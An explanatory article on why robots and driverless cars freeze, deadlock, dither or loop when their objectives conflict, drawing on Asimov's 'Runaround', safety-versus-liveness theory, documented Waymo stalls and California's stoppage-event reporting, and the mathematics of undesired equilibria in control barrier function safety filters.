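# Deadlock, freezing and oscillation in robots and autonomous vehicles with conflicting objectives

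## What does it mean for a robot to freeze, dither or deadlock?

Robots and driverless vehicles have to reach their destinations, avoid harming anyone, follow the rules of the road or the building, and do what people tell them. Usually a single action meets all of these demands. When no action does, the machine may stop for good, swing between two options, drive in circles, or wait for another machine that is waiting for it. The best-known early case is fictional, but the subject belongs partly to control theory and partly to computer science, where the study of stuck programs took off in the 1970s.

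### Speedy and the selenium pool

Isaac Asimov's short story "Runaround", published in the March 1942 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*, contains the first explicit statement of his Three Laws of Robotics: a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law; and it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the First or Second. In the story, two engineers on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, are running short of the selenium that keeps their life support going. Donovan sends a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a nearby pool. When Speedy does not come back, the men find it running in a huge circle around the pool.

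Powell eventually works out why. Something at the pool endangers Speedy. Donovan worded the order casually, so the Second Law pulls Speedy toward the pool only weakly, and the manufacturer had strengthened the Third Law because Speedy was expensive. Speedy therefore advances until the danger outweighs the order, then retreats until the order outweighs the danger again.

The arithmetic is easy to reproduce. Let d be the distance from the pool in metres. Suppose, with numbers that are purely illustrative, that the order pulls inwards with a constant strength of 2 and the danger pushes outwards with a strength of 200/d, which grows as the robot gets closer. The two cancel where 200/d = 2, at 100 metres. But "100 metres from the pool" is a whole circle of places, and the drives cancel equally well at every one of them. A step inwards or outwards meets a push that undoes it. A step sideways meets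 nothing. Any motion the robot still has, from momentum or a slightly wrong heading, therefore turns into motion along the ring, and Speedy circles. (A robot with no momentum at all could just as well stand still anywhere on the ring. The balance fixes the distance and leaves the place open.)

Changing the strengths of the two drives moves the ring but doesn't remove it. In the illustration, doubling the danger term widens the ring to 200 metres. The engineers try something similar when they put oxalic acid, which can destroy Speedy, in its path, and the robot settles into a new equilibrium. Powell finally breaks the deadlock by walking out into the heat and putting his own life at risk. The First Law then overrides both of the drives that had been cancelling each other, and Speedy comes to save him.

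As worded, the Laws rank obedience strictly above self-protection, so a robot that followed them would have gone straight to the pool, whatever happened to it there. Speedy gets stuck because it instead weighs the Second Law against the Third, and the two can cancel out. Designers of real machines face the same choice between ranking demands and weighing them.

### Four ways of getting nowhere

An embodied agent is a machine that senses and acts in the physical world, such as a robot, a drone or a driverless car. Its failures to make progress have different shapes:

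- Freezing: one agent stops short of its goal because it finds no acceptable action, although a way on exists. A car stands behind a parked van all afternoon with an empty lane beside it.
- Deadlock: two or more agents each wait for another to move, so none does. Two cars reach a crossroads together and each gives way to the other.
- Oscillation, or dithering: an agent switches repeatedly between actions without progress. A car pulls out to pass a cyclist, drops back, and pulls out again.
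- Looping: an agent repeats the same route or sequence of actions without finishing the task. A driverless taxi circles the block because the drop-off bay is full each time it comes round.

Speedy loops around a set of what control engineers call undesired equilibria, which are states other than the goal in which the controller commands no motion.

Authors use these terms differently. Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard (2026), in *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments*, count both mutual yielding and the freezing of an agent that deems every forward motion unsafe as deadlock. They call repeated adjustment without progress livelock. Chandra, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games*, a survey of robots that meet in doorways and corridors, note that deadlock often means convergence to an undesirable equilibrium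 in which the robots stall. The warehouse thesis *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) defines deadlock more narrowly, as a set of processes waiting endlessly for resources held by other processes in the same state. It uses livelock for all fruitless activity and oscillation for livelock that recurs in a pattern. In its example, two storage machines reach for the same shelf and each retreats to let the other in. If both keep doing so, they move forever without finishing the job.

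Freezing should be distinguished from deadlock because the two can require different fixes. A frozen car may need only a better forecast or a looser rule of its own. A car deadlocked with another can have a good forecast and good rules and still be stuck, because it is waiting for the other car to move.

### Safety and liveness

A machine can fail in any of these ways without breaking a safety rule. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) gave computer science a precise way to describe this by distinguishing two kinds of property in programs whose parts run side by side. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. In Lamport's first example, a producer puts messages into a buffer of limited size and a consumer takes them out. The safety requirement is that the producer never adds to a full buffer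 and the consumer never takes from an empty one. A producer that never sends anything meets this requirement. Lamport's safety proof also covers executions in which only one of the two processes ever runs, and he noted that a liveness proof has to exclude them.

Nearly half a century later, Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, explained more simply that safety concerns what a program is allowed to do and liveness concerns what it must eventually do. He had been generalising an older pair of ideas, one of which was that a program must terminate, but few of the programs he cared about were meant to. A warehouse fleet is likewise meant to keep running and to deliver every order.

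The exact definition of liveness came from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states, and if a program stops, its last state simply repeats for ever. A property is a set of executions. Call it P. Then:

- P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation can belong to P. The bad thing has happened, at an identifiable point, and nothing can mend it.
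- P is a liveness property if every finite opening stretch, however unpromising, has at least one continuation that belongs to P. The good thing can still come.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let S be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L be the set of all executions except those in S but outside P. Their intersection is P. L is a liveness property because otherwise some opening stretch would have all its continuations in S but outside P, and removing those from S would leave a smaller safety property that contains P. For a delivery robot, the task "arrive without ever hitting anyone" splits into "never hit anyone" and "eventually arrive".

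A parked robot's execution is a single state repeated forever. If that state is free of collisions, within the speed limit and on the correct side of the line, the robot will never break those rules, provided nobody runs into it and leaving aside whether it is safe to stand there. It will also never reach its destination. A specification made up only of such rules can therefore be satisfied by a robot that never moves. Chandra and colleagues write that roboticists frequently find that, in the interest of safety, most robots do not move at all. They give no count, so the remark is best read as testimony from practitioners.

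The definition is hard to use for detecting a stall. A car that has stood still for an hour may still drive off, so waiting can never disprove "the car eventually arrives". To raise an alarm, the designer has to set a deadline, which means deciding how long a robot must stand before it counts as stuck. With a deadline, the requirement becomes "the car arrives within forty minutes" (the figure is illustrative). This is formally a safety property, because a car that hasn't arrived by then has permanently violated it.

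Alpern and Schneider list freedom from deadlock among the safety properties, whereas in robotics deadlock is the standard example of a liveness failure. Both classifications make sense. In a closed program, a deadlock happens at a definite point and no continuation can undo it, so avoiding it is a safety property. But deadlock also keeps the robot from arriving, and arrival is a liveness property. A deadlock on a street is also less final, since a passer-by can wave one of the cars through.

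### The layers of a robot's software

Driverless cars and many other robots divide the work among layers of software. When the car is behind the parked van and a cyclist is coming the other way, perception turns readings from cameras and other sensors into a list of objects, here a stationary van and an approaching cyclist. Prediction estimates one or more places where each object could be over the next few seconds. The planner chooses a route to the destination, and a path and speed for the next stretch of that route, which here means either waiting or going round the van. The controller converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

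Some machines have a safety filter, which changes the planned command as little as possible to keep every rule the machine must never break. Many filters use a control barrier function, which is positive in safe states and limits how fast the machine may approach danger. A vehicle may also have remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere sends advice or a confirmation, for instance that the vehicle may cross the centre line. The vehicle still controls its own motion.

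A stall can begin in any of these layers. Perception may classify steam as a solid obstacle. Prediction may spread the cyclist's possible positions over the whole road. The planner may score two routes as equal, or the filter may cancel a command that the planner keeps issuing. Remote assistance may be slow to respond.

The link between prediction and planning is a particular source of trouble. Sinhmar and colleagues object that predicting neighbours' behaviour before choosing the robot's action relies on a strong assumption, that this behaviour is settled before the robot moves. In a crowded space, a neighbour's response may depend on the action the robot has yet to choose. The researchers' design has an upstream planner that supplies a path and a normal speed, a decision layer that speeds the robot up or slows it down along that path, and a low-level controller that tracks the result. The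 system replans the path only in rare cases, such as head-on meetings.

### Hard constraints and soft costs

This software represents demands as hard constraints or soft costs. A hard constraint is a condition the controller must never break, such as keeping a minimum distance from people. A soft cost is a penalty, such as one for lateness, that the controller weighs against other penalties. The general planning problem in Chandra and colleagues has both. The robot minimises a running total of costs, which can include its distance from the goal and abrupt changes of control, but the space it occupies must never overlap with the space another robot occupies. Its final state must also lie in the goal region. A planner that looks only a few seconds ahead usually cannot impose this last condition because the goal is too far away. When it can't, progress toward the goal counts only as a cost.

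Whether a demand is a penalty or a hard constraint can determine whether the car behind the van ever leaves. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the planner assigns a penalty of 1 to each second of waiting and 30 to crossing the painted centre line. If it predicts that the van will stay for more than thirty seconds, crossing has the lower penalty, and the car goes round once the cyclist has passed. If the line is a hard constraint, the car waits until the van leaves, however long that takes.

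Designers are right to make some conditions hard. If closeness to a pedestrian were only a penalty, a car that was late enough could accept it to save time. Soft objectives can also cancel each other out, as Speedy's drives did. Hard constraints fail differently, because constraints that are each reasonable may together permit no action except standing still, or no action at all.

### Where the conflict lies

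Some conflicts arise within a single agent. For the car behind the van, reaching its destination conflicts with its rule about the centre line, whether or not anyone else is on the road. The designer can in principle resolve this conflict alone, by changing a weight or allowing an exception.

Conflicts between agents are harder to see in any one machine's code, because the demands on each agent may be entirely consistent. Chandra and colleagues give a formal test for these conflicts. A robot's preferred trajectories are the paths it would follow if there were no obstacles or other robots. Two robots are in what the survey calls a social mini-game if every preferred trajectory of one overlaps with every preferred trajectory of the other, throughout some interval longer than a set minimum. The test requires every trajectory to overlap because a robot with an equally good path that stays clear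 can take that path instead. At a doorway wide enough for one, neither robot has such a path, so at least one must depart from its preferred trajectories.

A standing rule can also conflict with a person's instruction, as when a police officer waves a car through a red light or a passenger asks to get out where stopping is forbidden. Comparing penalties is not enough to settle this kind of conflict, because someone has to decide whose instructions count and on which matters. Speedy's trouble began with such a conflict, between Donovan's order and a built-in rule of self-protection. But once the robot was weighing the order's strength against the rule's, the conflict behaved like any internal one, and Speedy could not take a new order to return to base.

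A car that halts because of a fault, such as a dead sensor or a dropped data connection, may look from the pavement exactly like one that has frozen, but its demands are not in conflict, and repairing the fault gets it moving. The word "deadlock" is sometimes used for faults too. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* follows an established usage in which a "communication deadlock" is a halt caused by a broken flow of information, as when a warehouse worker waits for instructions that never arrive because of an error. One useful test is whether the machine would still have stopped if every component had worked as specified. If so, the cause lies in its demands or in how the software handles them. A conflict and a fault can in principle combine, as when a car freezes over a rule, asks a person remotely for permission, and gets no answer because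 the link is down. If the operator has not published a cause, outsiders cannot apply the test and have to treat the cause as unknown.

When a fault or a conflict prevents a driverless vehicle from continuing its trip, designers want it to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. It can do this by pulling over to the kerb or stopping in the lane.

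## Which real machines have got stuck, and on what conflict?

Many of the best-documented cases of a single machine getting stuck involve cars from Waymo, a large robotaxi operator that began as Google's driverless car project. This is poor evidence that Waymo's cars get stuck more often than other machines, because they drive in cities, where bystanders can film them with their phones. When a warehouse robot stands still for twenty minutes, only its owner's staff see it, and the owner has little reason to publicize it.

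The record of causes is also incomplete. Waymo has at least partly explained some of the stops, but bystander accounts are the only source for others.

### A right of way that the car didn't take

In August 2015 a cyclist, Gregg Tatum, described a standoff with one of Google's test cars at a four-way stop in Austin, Texas (Crowe, 2015, *A Cyclist’s Encounter with an Indecisive Google Self-Driving Car*). The car reached its line a fraction of a second before Tatum did, so it had the right of way. Tatum waited in a track stand, balancing on his stationary bicycle with both feet on the pedals. After several seconds the car inched forward, but when Tatum rocked his handlebars to keep his balance, it stopped abruptly. This happened three times, and the car was still less than halfway across when it finally drove on.

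The car had to choose between taking its right of way and waiting for Tatum, a cyclist who might be setting off. If Tatum read the situation correctly, the car's creeping made him correct his balance, and the car treated the correction as the start of a crossing and stopped until he was still again. The car oscillated between creeping and stopping, but Tatum inferred the cause from outside the car. Two Google testers inside were apparently typing, and he assumed they were teaching the software how to handle him.

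Brad Templeton, a consultant who had once worked with Google's team, told Crowe that the team had programmed special behaviour for four-way stops quite early in the project. A hard constraint against advancing while anyone else is present leaves a car standing at a busy junction, waiting for a clear gap while other drivers take its turn. The engineers softened that constraint by making the car a little more assertive. It is plausible but unconfirmed that the creeping in Austin was part of this change, in which case a fix for freezing had made the car dither.

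The length of the incident was also exaggerated in retelling. SFist (2015), relaying a *Washington Post* report, said the car moved in fits and starts for several minutes, but three rounds of several seconds each would last closer to half a minute.

### Routes that signs and cones had closed

In October 2021, people living on a dead-end stretch of 15th Avenue in San Francisco told reporters that Waymo cars kept driving in, making a multi-point turn and driving out again. CBS News' *Self-driving cars keep turning down a dead-end San Francisco street* reported one neighbour's estimate of a car every five minutes. Each car had a human driver aboard in case of emergencies.

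The Next Web (2021) quoted Waymo's explanation that cars heading north on 15th Avenue had to turn round because of "Slow Streets" signs on Lake Street. San Francisco used these signs to keep through traffic off certain streets, so the cars were obeying the same rules as any other driver.

This explains the U-turns but not why the route planner kept choosing a street that the cars could not get through. The Next Web's writer doubted that any human driver would go all the way down it. The planner may have used a map without the restriction, so that each car detected the signs only on arrival and the next car started from the same map. This is a guess, but if it is right, two layers of the software were in conflict, because the route required Lake Street and a rule forbade it. As far as the neighbours could tell, no individual car got stuck. Each one left after its U-turn, and only the fleet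 as a whole was looping.

Traffic cones also stopped a driverless Waymo van in Chandler, Arizona, in May 2021. The passenger, Joel Johnson, filmed the whole 41-minute trip, and CNN reconstructed it in *Traffic cones confused a Waymo self-driving car. Then things got worse*, carried by ABC 17 News. The van paused at a stop sign instead of turning onto a street lined with cones. It then made the turn but soon stopped, blocking part of a lane. After four minutes it backed up slightly and blocked more of the lane, and other drivers crossed a double yellow line to get past. A construction crew removed a cone from the van's path, but the van still didn't move.

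A few minutes later, the van pulled away while a Waymo worker was telling Johnson over the audio system that roadside help was coming. It stopped again among more cones further on. The roadside crew caught up, but as their driver walked towards the van, it drove off again for a short distance. The driver finally took over and delivered Johnson about twenty minutes late.

Waymo confirmed that one of its remote workers had given the van "improper" guidance about its path, which made it hard for the van to resume its route, but declined to elaborate. This human error was only part of the cause. Remote workers send guidance to vehicles that need it, so the van had presumably hesitated over the cones before the bad advice arrived. It is a reasonable inference that the underlying conflict was between a route along that street and the cones that closed part of it, since construction sites are a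 known difficulty for cars that rely on detailed maps. The van was still stuck after the cone was removed, so by then something other than the object in front of it was holding it there.

Waymo told the BBC that the van had operated safely throughout (*Waymo self-driving taxi confused by traffic cones flees help*). This is true in the sense that the van hit nothing, but it needed a human driver to finish the trip, which is a failure of liveness.

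### A car with no permitted way forward

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a stop with a much clearer cause. Waymo had begun testing on freeways but had not yet cleared all its vehicles for them. On a rainy October morning, a routing error sent an uncleared car onto US 101. It stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. According to Waymo's crash report, four vehicles went round it safely over the next two minutes and 18 seconds. Then an SUV tried to do the same, and a crash followed.

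A fault put the car on a freeway, where it was not allowed to drive. It seems to have stayed there because of a conflict between that restriction and the need to get out of a live traffic lane, since the only way out was along the freeway. Continuing to the next exit would have broken the restriction but might well have been safer, though this is hard to judge because nobody had yet approved the car's freeway driving.

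This account is precise because the crash led to a report. If the Honda had got past, as the other four vehicles did, there would have been no crash report and probably no public record of the stop.

### Stops without a known conflict

On 20 May 2026 a woman posted a video of herself behind two Waymo cars at a traffic light. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* reported that she sat through ten green lights before calling 911, and that the cars had not moved after fifty minutes. The two figures may cover different periods, since ten cycles in fifty minutes would mean five minutes per cycle, which is long for a traffic light.

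A video from the car behind cannot show whether the planner rejected every option, the link to the remote staff failed, or a sensor failed. If one Waymo was behind the other, the rear one may have been waiting for the front one rather than stuck itself. The cause is therefore unknown, as is whether there was any conflict between objectives.

After a jam of driverless Waymos in Phoenix one April, the company denied that too many people had ordered cars to the same place. Rose Law Group Reporter's *Waymo says software glitch caused a driverless traffic jam in Phoenix* quotes a spokesperson who blamed software that Waymo had since "addressed". The cause was probably a plain fault, but the explanation is too vague to show whether the program failed to run as designed or ran as designed and got stuck. A badly chosen penalty or an over-strict rule is also part of the software, and a company can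 fix either with an update.

Documented stalls caused by a conflict between posted rules and a person's directions are harder to find, but there is a record of the opposite failure, in which a car keeps going when it should hold back. On 20 November 2026 Waymo recalled its robotaxis to update how they handle closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person is directing traffic. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, notes that California had just banned the cars from its freeways, partly because one had tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock.

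### How California counts a stuck car

Half a dozen stories can't show how common such events are. The best place to find out is California, where the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses companies to carry passengers in driverless cars. Until late 2024, the CPUC did not require these companies to report details of any incident without a collision. It changed the rule after driverless cars had blocked traffic, light rail and emergency crews. Its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) records a long argument over what to count.

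The Commission's staff wanted a report every time a car reached a minimal risk condition. Three robotaxi companies, Cruise, Waymo and Zoox, wanted to report only the cars that somebody had to go and retrieve, because a car can reach a minimal risk condition without anything being wrong. San Francisco's transport agencies thought that even a count of every call for remote assistance could help. The Commission chose a term of its own, the "stoppage event", which has three conditions:

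- a car operating under a CPUC permit has stopped;
- it cannot proceed without outside assistance, which may be a remote worker's advice or someone turning up in person;
- the stop lasts at least a set time.

A stoppage must last thirty seconds to count in the monthly fleet totals and two minutes to get its own entry. Shorter stops also count in the totals if they needed in-person help. Waiting at a red light, yielding and picking up passengers are not stoppages, but if a routine stop turns into one, its length is measured from the moment the car stopped. For example, if a car waits ninety seconds at a red light and then needs forty seconds of remote help to leave on green, the stoppage lasts 130 seconds and gets its own entry.

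The definition covers little besides freezing. The car in Austin would not count as a stoppage event, because it kept creeping and got across without outside help. Nor would the cars on 15th Avenue, which kept moving, or a car that hesitates for five minutes and then sets off unaided. Of the cases above, the van in Chandler fits best, although that happened in Arizona.

For each event of two minutes or more, the company must report the time and place, and whether the car blocked a traffic lane, a bike lane, a crosswalk or the path of a fire engine. It must also report whether a passenger was aboard, how the stop ended and, if staff had to attend, when they arrived. It does not have to report the cause. The staff's original proposal asked for a narrative description of each event, but the requirements do not include one. Without some account of why the car stopped, readers cannot tell whether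 the cause was a conflict or a fault.

### The newest figures

The most recent data cover July to September 2026. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 161,824 stops in California at which Waymo's remote staff helped a car. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state in those three months, so there were 4.9 of these stops per 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter. The company reported 201 collisions over the same period, counting any contact however minor, or about one for every 800 assisted stops.

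Hubbard also puts the rate at about 4 stops per 100 rides. A passenger's chance of experiencing one is probably lower, because 47.9% of the miles had no rider aboard. If the stops are spread evenly over all the miles, an average passenger ride of 4.25 miles has about a 2% chance of including one. It is also unclear how long a stop must last to be counted, so the figure may not match either of the CPUC's thresholds, and many of the stops may have been short.

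Even if the number of stops per mile stays the same, total stops rise as the fleet grows. When the Commission adopted its rule in 2024, driverless cars carrying passengers in California were covering a little over two million miles a quarter. Waymo alone now drives about sixteen times as many miles a quarter.

More public information is available about Zoox's stops of two minutes or more than about Waymo's. Platform Aeronaut, a website that catalogues CPUC filings, lists 935 such incidents and 50,433 trip records for Zoox's driverless cars between April and June 2026. That is just under 2 incidents per 100 records, although a record need not be a completed trip. This ratio may not be reliable. For Zoox's cars with a human safety driver, the same quarter's files list 671 stoppage incidents but only 771 trip records, so the incident and trip files probably don't cover the same driving.

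Waymo's public file of the same kind contains one row for each quarter of 2025, according to Platform Aeronaut. Waymo claims confidentiality for its stoppage data, so these rows are presumably placeholders for entries it has withheld. A row cannot represent a single stop, because Waymo (2026) told the CPUC in a January filing that its cars had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in one day, during the San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025. Over 96% of those stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo released these numbers as an exception. It reported that 829 cars were in the affected area but gave no mileage, so we can't calculate a rate per mile to compare with Hubbard's.

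Waymo says its own number overstates the disruption. The total can include cars that were waiting in ordinary congestion or behind another stationary vehicle, which the Commission's definition was supposed to exclude. Waymo also argues that nobody can be certain a car needed the help it got unless an expert reviews each stop. These points are fair, but they are also reasons to release the individual entries, which an outside reviewer would need to tell a stuck car from one in a queue.

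### What reports and videos miss

City records, by contrast, miss incidents. The SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) list 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight on the day of the blackout, against six on the Saturday before. Waymo logged about 38 times as many stops. This ratio is not an exact measure of under-reporting, because the two counts cover slightly different hours and areas, and many of the logged stops may have bothered nobody. But the agency considers its own figures too low. Most of the 42 reports came from people who called the city's 311 line, the agency left out complaints that named no location, and its staff had more urgent work that evening than filling in reports.

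Driverless cars were making unplanned stops in San Francisco traffic lanes before the blackout. A California State Assembly paper describes a January 2023 letter in which the city's county transport authority listed 911 calls about the cars. The stops seemed to last from minutes to hours, and the reported ones were probably a fraction of the total.

Crash statistics are even less useful for finding stuck cars, because most stuck cars hit nothing. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that argued more broadly that crash statistics miss problems. Waymo cites data in which its cars cause far fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers do, but the investigation found that the cars had also disrupted emergency services and had close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

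That leaves videos and press stories, which favour incidents that are long, strange or funny. Newspapers picked up the Austin standoff from a post on a cycling forum, which CBS News' *Hipster Bikes Are Confusing Google's Self-Driving Cars* quotes. The Chandler case is unusually well known because its passenger had taken 146 Waymo rides and filmed this one for his YouTube channel. Its entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, is based on that video and the news stories that followed. A car that stood for three minutes on an empty street at four in the morning would appear in none of these places, though it might appear in a company's log with no cause given.

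Sorted by conflict, the documented cases are few and the confirmed causes fewer:

| Conflict | Case | Behaviour | Duration | Standing of the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right of way against caution near a cyclist | Austin, 2015 | Oscillation | Three rounds of several seconds | The cyclist inferred it |
| Planned route against street signs | San Francisco dead end, 2021 | Looping, across a fleet | One U-turn per car, by one estimate every five minutes | Waymo explained the U-turns but not the repeated routing |
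| Planned route against cones | Chandler, 2021 | Repeated freezing | Several stops, one of at least four minutes | Waymo confirmed bad remote guidance; the conflict is inferred |
| Leaving a live lane against a ban on freeway driving | US 101, San Francisco | Freezing, after a routing fault | 2 minutes 18 seconds before another car tried to pass and a crash followed | Waymo reported the routing error; the conflict is inferred |
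| Unknown | Two cars at a green light, 2026 | Standing still | About 50 minutes | Unknown |
| Probably none | Phoenix traffic jam | Blocking traffic | Unknown | Waymo blamed software |

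## Why can a robot stop for good in front of one obstacle?

A robot can stop for good in front of a single obstacle even when nothing else is moving and every component works as specified. This can happen with artificial potential fields, a steering method that the roboticist Oussama Khatib described in 1986. The goal attracts the robot, nearby obstacles repel it, and the robot moves in the direction of the combined force. The method is fast because it needs no planned path, but the robot stops wherever the forces cancel.

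Suppose a robot is driving due south towards a goal, and a round pillar with a radius of 1.5 metres is centred 3 metres north of that goal. In this illustrative example, the goal pulls the robot with a strength of 1 for every metre of distance. The pillar pushes it away with a strength that rises from zero at one metre from the pillar's surface to 5 at half a metre. When the robot is 5 metres north of the goal, it is half a metre from the pillar, so the pull and the push are both 5 and point in opposite directions. The robot stops there, even though the ground on both sides is open.

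Whether the robot stays there depends on how the forces change when it is nudged sideways. If it moves a small distance s to the east, the pull gains a westward component of s, because the goal is 5 metres away. The push gains an eastward component of 2.5s, because the pillar's centre is only 2 metres away. The eastward component is larger, so the robot keeps moving east and gets round the pillar. A long straight wall with its face in the same place would push the robot due north wherever it stood. Nothing would then oppose the westward component of the pull, and the robot would return to where it was.

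The stopping point at the pillar is a saddle, which attracts the robot from some directions and repels it in others. The one at the wall is asymptotically stable, so a robot that starts close enough ends up there and stays there.

### What a safety filter leaves over

A potential field adds the obstacle's push to the goal's pull, so avoidance is one influence among several. A safety filter makes it a hard constraint, using a function h of the robot's state x that is positive in safe states, zero on the edge of the safe region and negative beyond it. For the pillar, h can be half of the squared distance from the centre minus half of the squared radius. This h is a control barrier function if, in every safe state, the robot has some command available that satisfies

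dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. If α(h) is simply a constant times h, then h can shrink no faster than exponentially, so the robot has to slow down as it nears the pillar. On the edge, where h = 0, h may not fall at all.

The filter takes the command k(x) from an ordinary controller, called the nominal controller, and adds a correction v. At each instant it solves a small optimisation problem, a quadratic program:

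minimise ‖v‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h) under the command k(x) + v.

If a robot moves at exactly the velocity its controller commands, the correction v is zero whenever the nominal velocity already satisfies the constraint. Otherwise, v points directly away from the obstacle and is just large enough to satisfy the constraint. The filter therefore removes some of the motion towards the obstacle and leaves the sideways motion unchanged. If the nominal motion has no sideways part, the filtered velocity may be zero.

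Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, turn this into an exact result. They assume that the goal lies strictly inside the safe region and that the nominal controller would reach it from anywhere if there were no filter. The filter then adds stopping points only where h = 0 and the nominal motion points straight into the obstacle. (If the motors can't push in every direction, a matrix describing the directions they can push in modifies the second condition.)

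At a stopping point other than the goal, the nominal motion isn't zero, so the filter must be cancelling it. The filter corrects the command no more than necessary, so dh/dt equals −α(h) exactly. The robot is at rest, so dh/dt is also zero. Therefore α(h) = 0, which means h = 0. The correction points away from the obstacle, so the nominal motion it cancels must point directly toward the obstacle.

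The stopping points do not depend on α, or on which function h the designer picks to describe the same safe region. Making the filter more cautious changes how the robot approaches a stopping point but does not move the point. The robot stops on the edge of the safe region. Reis and Aguiar (2024) point out in *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework* that this can force designers to choose very conservative safety margins, because a stuck robot may be arbitrarily close to an unsafe state.

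### A trap behind a disc

A round pillar was harmless in the potential field above, but it can trap a robot whose controller weighs errors unequally. The standard example comes from Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*. The goal is again the origin and the obstacle is a disc of radius 1.5 centred on (0, 3). The controller measures progress with a control Lyapunov function, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, and which some available command can always reduce. Here it is

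V = ½(6x₁² + x₂²),

where x₁ is the distance east and x₂ the distance north. Squared sideways error counts six times as much as squared lengthwise error. A designer might choose such weights for a robot that should keep to the middle of a corridor.

Reis and colleagues use a controller that solves a single optimization problem, with avoidance as a hard constraint and the reduction of V as a soft cost. For this simple robot, it has the same stopping points as a filter fed with a nominal controller that always moves straight down the slope of V, so the result of Mestres and colleagues applies to it too.

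At (0, 4.5), the northernmost point of the disc, the desired motion is due south into the obstacle, so the robot stops. If it then slides a small distance s along the edge, x₁ becomes s and x₂ drops by about s²/3 because the disc curves away. The first term of V grows by 3s², while the second shrinks by 1.5s² because the robot is slightly nearer the goal in the north-south direction. Overall, V rises by 1.5s², so a controller that lowers V moves the robot back to (0, 4.5).

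With equal weights, the first term grows by only 0.5s², so V falls by s² and the robot gets past the obstacle. For a general weight ratio r, V changes by (r − 3)s²/2, so the robot gets past if r is below 3 and stays stuck if r is above 3.

The ratio of 3 is the robot's distance from the goal, 4.5, divided by the disc's radius, 1.5. A smaller disc is therefore less likely to trap the robot. If the radius were 0.5, with the same centre, the stopping point would be at (0, 3.5) and the switch would come at a ratio of 7, so the robot would get past with the original weights. A flat wall is like a disc of infinite radius, so it traps the robot at any weights.

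Robots that start far from the trap can also get stuck in it. In a simulation by Reis and colleagues, a robot that starts at (4, 4), well clear of the disc, never reaches the goal. Calculating the size of the area from which robots end up in a trap is harder than locating the trap, and researchers are still working on it. *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems* (2026) studies the problem for one simple class of systems.

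### Counting the stopping points

The trap has company. The robot can stop on the edge only where the slope of V lines up with the slope of h, which gives two equations:

6x₁ = cx₁ and x₂ = c(x₂ − 3), with c positive.

If x₁ is zero, the robot is either at the top of the disc, where c = 3 and it is trapped, or at the bottom, where c = −1. The bottom fails the test because the desired motion there takes the robot away from the disc. If x₁ isn't zero, c must be 6, so x₂ is 3.6 and the equation of the circle gives x₁ as about ±1.37.

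V is 10.125 at the trap and reaches its maximum along the edge, 12.15, at each of these two shoulders, which are saddle points. A robot on the edge between the shoulders slides to the trap, while one beyond them slides round the disc to the goal.

This example fits a general result. Mestres and colleagues prove that if every undesired equilibrium is either a saddle or a trap, a filter around a single bounded obstacle in the plane produces an odd number of them, 2l − 1, of which l are saddles. The example is the case l = 2, with two saddles and one trap. The paths leading into the saddles divide the plane into l regions, and all the paths within a region end at the same place, either a trap or the goal. One region leads to the goal and each of the others to its own trap, so there is one more saddle than there are traps.

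As the designer evens out the weights, r falls and the saddles move up the disc, because their height is x₂ = 3r/(r − 1). At r = 3 they reach the top and merge with the trap, leaving one saddle, which is the case l = 1 in the count. If the safe region is instead a bounded area with the robot inside, the number of equilibria is even, half of them are saddles, and there may be none at all.

Both counts assume that the stopping points are separate, but they may not be if the obstacle has a flat edge. Mestres and colleagues describe a system in the plane where the robot can come to rest anywhere along a flat stretch of the obstacle one unit long. This happens for every linear controller that would stabilise the robot without the filter.

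### Only curvature along the edge matters

The published stability test is stricter than the example needs. Let H_V and H_h be the matrices of second derivatives of V and h, which describe how the two functions curve. By Theorem 2 of Reis and colleagues, an equilibrium on the edge is asymptotically stable if H_V − cH_h is positive definite, meaning that it gives a positive value in every direction. At the trap, H_V has 6 and 1 on its diagonal, H_h has 1 and 1, and c is 3. H_V − cH_h therefore has 3 and −2 on its diagonal, and the negative entry means that the paper's own example fails the test as worded.

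The theorem is still true, because it gives only a sufficient condition, and a trap may exist without meeting it. But the proof requires the matrix to be positive only in directions along the edge. At the top of the disc that direction is east-west, and the relevant entry is 3, half of which is the 1.5 in the calculation above. The −2 belongs to the north-south direction, where it has no effect on stability. If the robot drifts slightly north of the disc, the desired motion brings it back at a rate that depends only on α.

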